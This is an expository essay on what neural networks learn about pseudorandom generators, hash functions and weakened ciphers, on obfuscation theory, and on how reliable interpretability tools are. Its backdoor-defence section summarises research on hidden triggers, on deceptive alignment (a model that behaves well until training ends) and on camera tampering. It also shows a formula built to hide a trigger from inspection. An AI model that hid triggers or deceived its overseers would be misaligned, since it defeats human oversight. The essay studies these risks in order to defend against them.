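*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) trained four-layer transformers with up to about 50 million weights on much smaller versions of these generators. When the generators had 16-bit states, the networks predicted nearly every output correctly after seeing 128 outputs from a new sequence, although they had never trained on either of its constants, a and c. A single network trained on several types of generator got more than 90% right after 512 outputs. Its middle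 layers separated the types, although the training data had no labels for them.

For a modulus m, the networks needed about ½√m outputs to exceed 90% accuracy. That is 128 outputs for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest modulus in the study. For the largest modulus, training used over five billion tokens, and the network reached 93% accuracy near the end of a sequence of 1,280 outputs. If the trend continued to NumPy's 128-bit state, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs.

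At the smallest sizes, a computer can predict the sequence by brute force. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that trying every possible a, c and starting state takes 3.75 × m^2.5 basic operations. For m = 2¹⁶ this is about four trillion, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The experiment showed that gradient descent can find a method that takes much less computation, without being given the rule.

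They also tested how little output a network needs, using a linear congruential generator that outputs only the top bits of its state. With m = 2¹⁶ and a single bit per step, each output is consistent with 32,768 different states. A network trained on this version predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It must have combined information from many earlier bits, because the top bit takes 65,536 steps to repeat and so the network had no earlier cycle to copy. The earlier bits contained enough information, since 45 bits can specify a, c and the starting state.

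### Starting with easier sequences

Training directly on large moduli stalled. For m = 2²⁰, a network that started from random weights predicted the 640th output correctly only 4% of the time after 75,000 training steps. Tao and Barkeshli therefore used a curriculum, in which training starts with easier examples. They began with the weights of a network trained on m = 2¹⁸ and mixed in 1% of sequences from that modulus, reducing the share to zero as training continued. Accuracy at the 640th output rose to 97%, mostly because of the starting weights.

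This resembles the staircase functions from the theory of gradient descent, where learning an easy part creates a signal for learning the next. A network's failure to learn a function directly may therefore be weak evidence about whether it could learn that function after training on related ones. But a curriculum needs an easier version that shares something useful with the full function, and nobody expects a network to progress gradually from weak versions of a secure cipher to the full one.

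The embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network assigns to its input symbols, suggest what carries over. In a network trained on the 16-bit generator described above, the main direction of variation among the embeddings tracked the number of 0s in a byte, and the next tracked the number of separate runs of 0s. Rotating a byte changes neither number if its two ends are treated as joined, so the network placed 00010111, 00101110 and 01011100 together, although their values are 23, 46 and 92. This grouping makes sense for a generator that rotates its output by varying amounts, and it also appeared at larger moduli.

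However, the first four directions account for only about 15% of the variation in the embeddings, and the fifth and sixth had no clear meaning. The researchers didn't alter these directions to test whether the predictions depend on them. Attention in the first layer peaks at distances of 64, 128 and 256, which suggests that looking back in powers of 2 still helps, but the researchers leave a full account of the mechanism to future work. The embeddings show which bytes the network treats as similar, but very little about how it predicts the next byte.

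### Inverting a few steps of a hash function

Cryptographic hash functions are much harder. Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, trained small networks to produce a message with a given MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 or SHA-3 hash. This tests whether gradients can guide a network through the operations used to compute a hash, although learning to compute one is a different task.

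Gradients need smooth functions, so he let bits take any value between 0 and 1 and replaced the logical operations with formulas that agree with them at 0 and 1. For example,

a XOR b = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

The network output a message, a smooth version of the hash function computed its hash, and training adjusted the weights to bring that hash closer to the target. This provided more information than examples alone would, because the error was calculated through every step of the hash function.

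The smooth version soon loses information because repeated operations push the values towards 0.5. With this formula, 0.9 XOR 0.9 is 0.18, and 0.18 XOR 0.9 is 0.756. After 20 of SHA-1's 80 steps, changing an input bit from 0 to 10⁻¹² made one output bit exactly 0.5 at the computer's precision.

After training, Goncharov rounded the proposed messages to ordinary bits and counted the wrong bits in their hashes. The table gives averages over 1,024 tests. He calls a step of any of the functions a "round", the term SHA-3's designers use, but one SHA-3 round does much more than one step of MD5.

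| Function | Steps | Message length | Wrong bits, network | Wrong bits, random message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | 1 of 80 | 32 bits | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| SHA-1 | 2 of 80 | 64 bits | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SHA-1 | 5 of 80 | 160 bits | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| MD5 | 4 of 64 | 128 bits | 53.1 | 63.9 |
| SHA-256 | 4 of 64 | 128 bits | 110.0 | 128.1 |
| SHA-3 | 2 of 24 | 64 bits | 127.6 | 128.2 |

The networks did no better than random guessing at seven or eight steps of SHA-1 with messages longer than 160 bits. Shorter messages were easier, partly because there are fewer possible ones. For two rounds of SHA-3 with 16-bit messages, of which there are only 65,536, a network inverted 997 of 1,024 hashes exactly. With 24-bit messages it was barely better than chance.

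Addition was the main obstacle in SHA-1, because carries let one bit affect many others. When Goncharov replaced every addition in two-step SHA-1 with XOR, the network made no errors. He doesn't consider his method an attack, and it is far weaker than the SAT solver that Zaikin used on 29-step MD5. These networks had at most four layers of a few hundred to a thousand units. Larger ones might do better, but Goncharov saw little improvement when he enlarged the network for one step of SHA-1.

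### Telling a weakened cipher from random data

Networks have been more useful against shortened block ciphers, which encrypt short blocks of data by repeating a simple round with a secret key. The usual test case is Speck32/64, which has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. It divides the block into two halves, L and R. Gerault, in *AI VS Cryptanalysts*, gives the round as

new L = ((L rotated right by 7) + R) XOR k

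new R = (R rotated left by 2) XOR new L,

where k is a part of the key that changes from round to round.

*Differential cryptanalysis* means encrypting two messages that differ in chosen bits and looking for patterns in how the results differ. For Speck, the standard choice is to flip the one bit of L that the rotation moves to the top position. The addition drops any carry out of that position, so after one round the results always differ in exactly the top bit of each half. In later rounds carries make the difference less predictable, but some differences remain more common than they would be in random data.

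In *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 using Deep Learning*, Gohr (2019) trained a network to detect what remains of this pattern. The training data contained encrypted pairs that started with the chosen difference, labelled 1, and random pairs, labelled 0. The network had ten blocks of layers and gave each pair a score between 0 and 1. Such a network is called a *neural distinguisher*. Gohr's code for the paper, *deep speck*, contains trained distinguishers for five to eight rounds.

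A distinguisher can help to recover a key. The attacker guesses the key for the last round, uses the guess to undo that round, and passes the result to the distinguisher. A correct guess tends to give a higher score, because the data have then been through one fewer round and look less random. Gohr combined this method with ordinary techniques for adding rounds at the start, and attacked 11 rounds of Speck with much less computation than earlier methods needed.

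Gohr's paper started a small field. In *Survey*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues counted 238 citations of it by February 2025 and reviewed 71 papers on neural distinguishers. *Improved (Related-key) Differential-based Neural Distinguishers for SIMON and SIMECK Block Ciphers* (2022) lists attacks on 13 rounds of Speck and 16 rounds of Simon, a related cipher. *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022) cites distinguishers for up to 9 rounds of Speck and 12 of Simon. *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023) reports the first practical attack on 17 rounds of Simeck, which combines ideas from Speck and Simon.

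*Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) applies neural networks to a method that encrypts sets of messages and looks for regularities in the combined results. A network found a regularity in 7 rounds of the cipher SKINNY, and the researchers used that regularity to recover keys from 15 rounds.

| Cipher | Rounds with a neural distinguisher | Rounds with key recovery | Full number of rounds |
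|---|---|---|---|
| Speck32/64 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Simon32/64 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| Simeck32/64 | 12 | 17 | 32 |
| SKINNY-64-64 | 7 | 15 | 32 |

None of these attacks works on a cipher with its full number of rounds, and the ciphers are small ones designed for devices with little computing power. Methods without networks have also reached at least 14 rounds of Speck, though they need nearly as much computation as trying all 2⁶⁴ keys. The results don't conflict with the theory of learning, since a cipher with too few rounds isn't a pseudorandom function. A distinguisher only detects a statistical trace that the missing rounds would have removed, and doesn't learn to encrypt.

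### How much could analysts explain?

Gohr's network did better than a method based on the complete distribution of differences, so it must have used something besides the difference between the two encrypted messages. It could do this because carries depend on the numbers themselves, not only on how they differ. *Improved (Related-key) Differential-based Neural Distinguishers for SIMON and SIMECK Block Ciphers* credits an earlier study with explaining how the network works, but Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) still wrote that the specific features such networks exploit "remain unclear".

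Some more recent work restricts the network or its training data instead of explaining the network afterwards. The SKINNY researchers limited the training data to certain parities because they wanted interpretable results. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) proposes limiting the weights of Gohr's network to −1, 0 and 1 and replacing its multiplications with Boolean logic. This is meant to save computation, but it would also make the network more like the whole-number network that Jane Street built for MD5. The network might still be unreadable, because training would have chosen its connections.

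The clearest explanation of a network trained on encryption comes from a different kind of attack, which exploits the hardware that runs the cipher. Devices that encrypt data leak information through their power consumption, and networks can learn to recover keys from measurements of it. These attacks work against devices that run full AES, but they don't break the cipher itself. Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025), in *It's Not Just a Phase*, examined what these networks learn.

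The devices they studied protect a secret byte s by choosing a random byte r, called a mask, and handling r and s XOR r separately. Neither byte reveals s by itself. On two of the three targets, power consumption depends mainly on how many 1s each of the two bytes contains. The secret byte has an even number of 1s exactly when these two counts are both even or both odd.

For one target, the network improved in two sudden jumps. After the first, its predictions distinguished secret bytes with many 1s from those with few. After the second, they also distinguished even counts from odd ones, and the two main directions in its activations formed a grid that alternated between even and odd. The grid had about nine divisions each way, which matches the nine possible counts of 1s in a byte. When the researchers held one direction at an extreme value, the network's output depended mainly on the other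 byte, as they had predicted from their explanation. This let them recover the masks without knowing any of them beforehand. Because they already needed to know the relevant part of the key, the analysis can only explain an attack that has succeeded.

Karayalçin and colleagues had a good idea of what to look for, because the protection scheme defines the two bytes that a network must combine. So did Tao and colleagues with linear congruential generators, because textbooks had long described the short cycles of the low bits. Analysts had less guidance for permuted generators and shortened ciphers, and they explained less. The networks may use less readable methods there, or people may not yet have found the right description. Gohr's network used a regularity that the standard tables of differences leave out, but its accurate predictions were not enough to show people what that regularity was.

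## Whether structure that exists can always be recovered

When analysts fail to explain a network such as Gohr's, its computation may have no readable version, or it may have one that they haven't found. Even when a short readable program exists, recovering it from the weights in a reasonable time can be impossible.

With unlimited time, one could recover any structure that exists by testing every program in order of length. But this is hopeless even for tiny programs. The parity of 20 bits needs only 19 gates, yet by the counting formula for Boolean circuits, a circuit of that size takes about 246 bits to write down, so a blind search would face up to 2^246 candidates.

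In practice, people rely on hints from outside the weights, as Alex did with MD5 and Nguyen did with modular multiplication. Cryptographers have studied the worst case, where someone has deliberately removed every hint.

### What an obfuscated program can hide

An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into one that computes the same function and isn't much longer or slower. A reader of the new program would learn nothing they couldn't learn by running it. Barak and colleagues call this last condition the "virtual black box" property, and in 2001 they proved that no efficient obfuscator can achieve it for all programs.

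Their proof uses two programs that share two secret strings, α and β, of perhaps 128 bits each. The first program outputs β if its input is α, and a string of zeros otherwise. The second takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only run the two programs on inputs of their choice will almost certainly see nothing but zeros, because any other result requires guessing a 128-bit string. They can't tell the first program from one that always outputs zeros. But someone who has the text of both programs can run the second on the first and get a 1. This works however much an obfuscator has scrambled the text, because the scrambled programs still compute the same functions.

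The rest of the proof merges the two programs into one. If one-way functions exist, the result also covers obfuscators with unlimited time and obfuscators that only have to hide a single bit of information. If factoring is hard, it also covers networks with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates.

This is encouraging for interpretability in one respect, because it proves that a program's text, or a network's weights, can reveal far more than any feasible number of test runs. But Barak and colleagues designed their programs so that anyone could reconstruct the source code from any equivalent program, and they call the counterexample somewhat contrived. An obfuscator that fails on these programs might still hide everything about others.

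They therefore proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient test should be able to distinguish their obfuscated versions. For example, a readable program with three XOR gates and a table of eight detectors both compute four-bit parity. If we pad the shorter one to the same length with gates that do nothing and then obfuscate both, no efficient test can distinguish the result that began as the readable program from the one that began as the table.

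A method that finds the XOR gates in the first obfuscated program must then report them about equally often in the second, which never had any. So the method must be working out a readable program for the function from scratch, not recovering the original steps. This is easy for parity, where sixteen outputs are enough, but may be infeasible for a function that is hard to learn from its outputs.

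Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't hide anything that you can efficiently work out from every program for the function. It also guarantees nothing about two programs that compute different functions. The definition doesn't require the obfuscated program to look confusing. An obfuscator with unlimited time could satisfy it by always returning the first Boolean circuit, in alphabetical order, that has the right size and computes the function, and that circuit might be easy to read.

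Still, Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would hide essentially as much as any other obfuscator could. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) describes a related notion, best-possible obfuscation, which reveals no more than any equivalent program does. Nobody knew how to build an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator in 2001, but Jain, Lin and Sahai have since built one whose security rests on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

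### One answer for two different reasons

Structure can be hard to recover even if nobody has hidden it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, by Paul Christiano, gives an example involving prime numbers, in which a simple procedure returns the same answer for two different reasons.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its factors. It takes a random number a below n, calculates aⁿ, and passes n if dividing the result by n leaves a remainder of a. With a = 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, while 15 fails because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8. Primes always pass, and nearly all other numbers fail at least once when a few values of a are tried.

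However, 561 passes for every a, although it is 3 × 11 × 17. If p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So a^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, then a^561 and a both leave remainder 0 for that prime. Since a^561 and a leave the same remainders when divided by 3, 11 and 17, they also leave the same remainder when divided by the product, 561, so 561 passes the test.

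Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers. For a prime n, p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p, because the only prime factor is n itself. The same condition holds for 561, whose prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish the two cases. It uses the fact that, modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 give 1 when squared. The test starts with a^(n−1) and halves the exponent as long as the result is 1. For a prime, the first result other than 1 must be −1. With n = 561 and a = 2, the powers are as follows.

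| Exponent of 2 | 560 | 280 | 140 | 70 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 561 | 1 | 1 | 67 | 166 | 263 |

The test can stop at 67. Its square is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 squared is 1 modulo 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor −1 (equivalently, 560) modulo 561, so 561 can't be prime.

Studying the first test closely would not be enough to discover this better one. The usual way to calculate 2^561 is to double the exponent repeatedly, adding 1 where necessary, which gives the exponents 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140, 280 and 561. The Fermat test therefore calculates 67 and then its square, 1 (modulo 561), on the way to its answer. If a network worked like this, a researcher could read both values off its activations. But the Fermat test doesn't use the fact that 67 is an unusual square root of 1, so the researcher would have to know from number theory that this matters.

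Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one automatically. He points out that mathematicians knew only the Fermat test for many years before finding stronger ones in the 1970s. The stronger tests are also somewhat more complicated, so a learning process might find the Fermat test and miss them. He would be more hopeful if someone could turn the Fermat test into a stronger one with a few changes that take less information to specify than the Fermat test itself.

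He is concerned with AI systems that choose actions by predicting what sensors will show. A system might predict that a camera will show smiling people either because they will be happy or because somebody will have tampered with the camera. If no efficient procedure could tell these two cases apart, interpretability couldn't either, however well researchers understood the system.

An efficient procedure does exist for prime numbers, and Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked one. He considered this weak evidence for the sweeping claim that all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. He guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The no-coincidence conjecture wouldn't settle this even if it were true,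 because it concerns only whether explanations exist.

### Catching a strange input without understanding the program

It may be possible to detect that a program is behaving abnormally without recovering its structure. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the class of functions used, each of which outputs 0 or 1.

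1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects one input, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which disagrees with f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

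The defender sees the function's full description. A class is *defendable* if the defender has a strategy that nearly always wins, whatever the attacker does. The trigger has to be random because if the attacker could choose it, they could also swap the roles of the two functions, and then no defender could do better than chance.

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples a learner needs. If it is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. With the same VC dimension and an ε of one in a thousand, the attacker can limit any defender to winning about 50% of the time.

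With limited time, every class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable. The defender can learn the function again from random examples, which will rarely include the trigger, and compare the relearned function's answers with the original's. The converse is false. Christiano and colleagues describe an artificial class of random functions that nobody can learn efficiently but that is easy to defend.

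Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single input bits until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to follow the given input through the tree and check whether reaching an answer takes unusually many questions. This is much faster than any method of learning the tree.

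But if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, some planted behaviour is undetectable even to people who can inspect the whole network.

The theorem doesn't show that trained networks are defendable, even though ordinary training produces only functions that training can learn. It applies to a class in which an efficient method can learn every function, for every distribution of inputs, and nobody has shown that the functions networks learn in practice belong to such a class.

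The random trigger is also unrealistic for the danger that motivated this work, a model that behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that such a model would choose when to misbehave, and that a newly trained copy might develop the same problem. ARC would therefore prefer defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, as the decision-tree defence does.

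Even a small formula can make this difficult. Suppose that a function of 30 bits should output 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and an attacker wants it to output 1 also when the first 29 bits are all 1. Written plainly, the altered function is

(x₂₉ AND x₃₀) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₂₉).

The second bracket is 1 for only one input in about 540 million, so a defender who sees it become 1 has good reason to be suspicious. But Thomas Read found an equivalent formula, with nested brackets, in which every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. No single gate then does anything unusual when the trigger arrives, so the defender would first have to rewrite the formula in something like its plain form.

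### Does training also supply the key?

It may still be possible to recover the structure of an obfuscated program. Somebody who obfuscates a program starts with a clean version and some random numbers, which together are no harder to describe than the result. If gradient descent could find the obfuscated program, it could perhaps find the clean version and the random numbers just as easily. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender given the attacker's secret key would easily win against their obfuscated Boolean circuits. A network's developers can observe the entire training process, including the data, which might give them something equivalent to a key.

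The reply is strongest for programs that someone obfuscated on purpose. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation, but it considers most trained networks "largely obfuscated" to people in an informal sense. These networks may never have had a clean version. For instance, a record of how Pythia's athlete lookup developed could help researchers, but it presumably wouldn't contain a readable program that training later scrambled.

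Gradient descent may not find the key even if it is short, as the parity of a large hidden subset shows. The training objective would also have to reward finding the key. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a network trained to recognise primes would lose almost no accuracy by using the Fermat test and getting those 43 wrong.

Whether recovery works on ordinary networks is partly an empirical question. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers by standard methods and tried to turn them into programs in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They first rewrote each network as a very long program in a version of RASP. They then removed the parts that made little difference to the output and replaced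 the remaining parts with simple standard operations where they could.

One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its first program had 16,201,616 lines, and the final one had three. The short program calculates each character's share of the string and uses these shares as the scores for the possible answers. The first program for a single-layer network had 56 lines, and the final one was an equivalent three-line program.

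Huang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the short program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of test inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The formal languages in the table are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets.

| Type of task | Recovered, if the network handled longer inputs | Recovered, if it did not |
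|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Nobody had designed these networks to be readable, and the researchers needed no key. The results support the optimistic view that networks which generalise tend to contain readable programs. But the tasks are small and artificial. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training text is so varied, though they think parts of one might. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids some of the difficulty by extracting programs from a "Discrete Transformer", a transformer variant built for this purpose, but this doesn't help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

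The failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues argue that networks which can't handle longer inputs probably contain no short program. But their method also failed on a network for brackets nested up to three deep, although it succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. The method has to replace a rescaling step in the network with a simpler one, and that didn't work in this network. It would be odd if three were the only one of these depths without a readable solution, so the method probably missed a program that was there.

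## What interpretability tools report when there is little or nothing to find

Interpretability tools can miss structure that a network has, as Huang and colleagues' method probably did, so the reliability of a "no structure" finding depends on how often the tool has missed structure before. Tools can also report structure that the network doesn't have, and a finding of structure is less reliable the more often the tool has done this.

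The best-known example of the second kind comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to correlate with the emotions in the photographs, because it had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 positive results.

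*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. This correction is less helpful when results are well above chance but no better than the same tool achieves on an untrained network.

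An untrained network's random weights scramble the words of a review but still preserve information about them, so a probe trained on the activations can learn that reviews containing "terrible" tend to be negative. The probe correctly detects information about sentiment in the activations, but the network hasn't learned to recognise sentiment.

### Flipping one bit in MD5

A tool can miss structure that is certainly there, as MD5 illustrates. After 32 of its 64 steps, the state is four 32-bit words, and each of the 128 bits has an exact definition. A researcher who didn't know this might flip one bit at a time and count how many output bits change.

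The remaining 32 steps are enough for the avalanche effect to spread the change, so about 64 of the 128 output bits flip, whichever bit the researcher chose. The count in a single test typically differs from 64 by about 6. If the researcher averaged the counts over 1,000 messages, nearly all the scores would lie between 63.5 and 64.5, and the differences would be sampling noise. A program that ranks components by importance would still print a ranking, but it would print a different one for another set of messages.

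The researcher would learn much more by looking at the state one step later. Step 33 computes

new A = B + rotate(A + (B XOR C XOR D) + word of the message + constant),

with a rotation of four places. Flipping one bit of D changes the same bit of the XOR. After the rotation and the additions, this usually changes only one or a few neighbouring bits of the new A, starting four places along. Flipping a bit of B has an effect in two places, because B also enters the sum directly. Repeating this for all 128 bits would reveal the four words and the rotation.

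The same intervention can reveal a lot or nothing, depending on where researchers measure its effect. To use it on the puzzle network, they would first have to work out where one step ends and the next begins. Even then, the experiment would reveal only local structure.

### Swapping activations between inputs

A more precise method, called an interchange intervention, is to run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Researchers test a proposed algorithm by making the same swap in the algorithm and comparing the results.

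The four-bit parity program from the beginning computes XOR(XOR(a, b), XOR(c, d)). On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the inner values are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. On 1, 1, 0, 0, both inner values are 0. If a neuron holds the first inner value, copying its activation from the second run into the first should change the output from 1 to 0. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

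For MD5, this test is excellent at confirming a correct hypothesis. If some neurons hold the word B after step 32, swapping their values changes the 128-bit output exactly as an ordinary MD5 program predicts. Predictions from a wrong hypothesis would almost never match all 128 bits. But the test doesn't suggest which hypotheses to try, and a researcher who didn't suspect MD5 would have no algorithm to compare the network with.

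The score also depends on which output is tested. Jane Street's complete puzzle network outputs 0 for nearly every input, and nearly every swap would leave it at 0. The hypothesis that the network always outputs 0 would therefore be almost perfectly accurate on that output.

Activation swaps can also succeed for trivial reasons. In a plain stack of layers, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so replacing all of one layer's activations with those from another input makes the network produce the output it would give for that other input. This happens even if the network is untrained or only implements a lookup table.

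### Probes and control tasks

When a probe finds information in a network's activations, researchers often assume that the network computed or uses it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information that probes could read. They warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

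Probes would give a misleading picture of the MD5 network. MD5 uses every word of the message once in each of its four rounds, so the network has to carry the message through most of its layers. A probe could read the message's first letter from a layer about three quarters of the way through. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, would predict the first bit of the hash no better than chance until close to the last layer. Both results would be correct, but they would make the network look as if it copies its input for about two thousand layers and then produces random bits.

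A more powerful probe can give misleading results by doing the computation itself. If two neurons hold a and b, a linear probe can't compute XOR(a, b) from them, but a probe with its own hidden layer can, even if the network never does.

A linear probe can still memorise its training labels. Pythia 2.8B represents each token with 2,560 numbers in every layer, so a linear probe has 2,560 adjustable weights. That is generally enough to fit any labels for 1,500 athletes, even random ones, so the probe's accuracy on the athletes it was trained on means very little.

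Hewitt and Liang proposed the *control task* as a safeguard in 2019. Researchers give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also learns the random labels with 92% accuracy. Memorising words might explain most of its success. A simpler probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels would be better evidence that the network encodes parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

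Control tasks don't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. To test that, researchers can remove the information from the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes, a method called amnesic probing. Control tasks also don't show whether training put the information there, which requires a comparison with an untrained network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several studies have found that probes recover linguistic information with high accuracy even from random representations.

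### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder relies on the assumption that activations are sums of a few items from a large dictionary. This assumption can hold even if the items don't mean anything useful.

The 128 state bits of MD5 can be split into 32 groups of four. Each group has sixteen possible patterns, so a dictionary with one item per pattern needs 512 items. Every state activates 32 of them, one per group, and their sum reproduces the state exactly. Each item has an exact description, such as "bits 5 to 8 are 1011". But any other way of grouping the bits would work just as well, and none of these dictionaries explains how MD5 gets from one step to the next.

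For a lookup table, a large enough dictionary could have one item per athlete. These items would be easy to label and would amount to the microfeatures that Google DeepMind's team described. A reader could use them to identify the entry, but not to explain how the network finds the sport.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 dictionary items from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each item from examples of text that activated it. The model then received other examples with certain words marked, and judged from the description whether those words activated the item.

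In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word looked different each time. These scores were close to chance. The measure can therefore detect a complete lack of consistent structure, but it doesn't reliably distinguish learned structure from other structure.

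The control also suggests that the structure in random networks can come from the input. A random network still represents a given word consistently, and most words are rare, so the input is already sparse. Heap and colleagues used small artificial examples to show that random layers can preserve this sparsity and might strengthen it, but they don't claim to know which effect dominates in language models. An item that responds only to the word "serendipitous" would be a correct finding about a random network, but it would be little evidence that the network had learned anything.

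Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones: how widely an item's activation spreads over different words. An item that responds to a single word scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. The score rose in later layers of trained networks, as expected if the items became more abstract, but tended to stay low in random networks. They call this only a rough indication of abstractness, and they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. They cite an earlier study of chess games in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

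The dictionaries also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Many dictionaries may describe the activations about equally well, like the different groupings of MD5's bits. Or the model may have far more real features than the dictionary has room for, so that each run captures a different selection. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

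### Many circuits for one network

Automated circuit discovery looks for a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour on some task. A typical method removes components one at a time, or replaces their activations, and keeps those for which the change affects that behaviour.

In a network that computes MD5, nearly every component that isn't just a copy affects the output, so the method would return almost the whole network, or nothing if the cutoff for importance were too high. Either result would make the network look unstructured, even though it is built from the same few kinds of gate repeated thousands of times.

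On a lookup table, the method can find meaningless circuits. In the toy network that stored the sports of four athletes, the first neuron alone gives the right answer for Tim Duncan, and the second alone does so for LeBron James. A search on Duncan would find a one-neuron circuit for basketball that fails on James, and a search on James would find a different one that fails on Duncan.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a trained network has a single best circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. Its 18 connections allow at most 262,144 circuits, so they could try them all. They found 85 that gave the right answers on their own.

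They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, consistently with their activations and with each other. There were about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its variables under interchange interventions. XOR has many such algorithms. For example, one can compute it as

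(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

or as

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms on this network. They found that both fit, with 159 ways to place one or the other among the neurons with perfect accuracy.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, up to about four. Networks with more to compute may leave less room for alternative explanations, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in language models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

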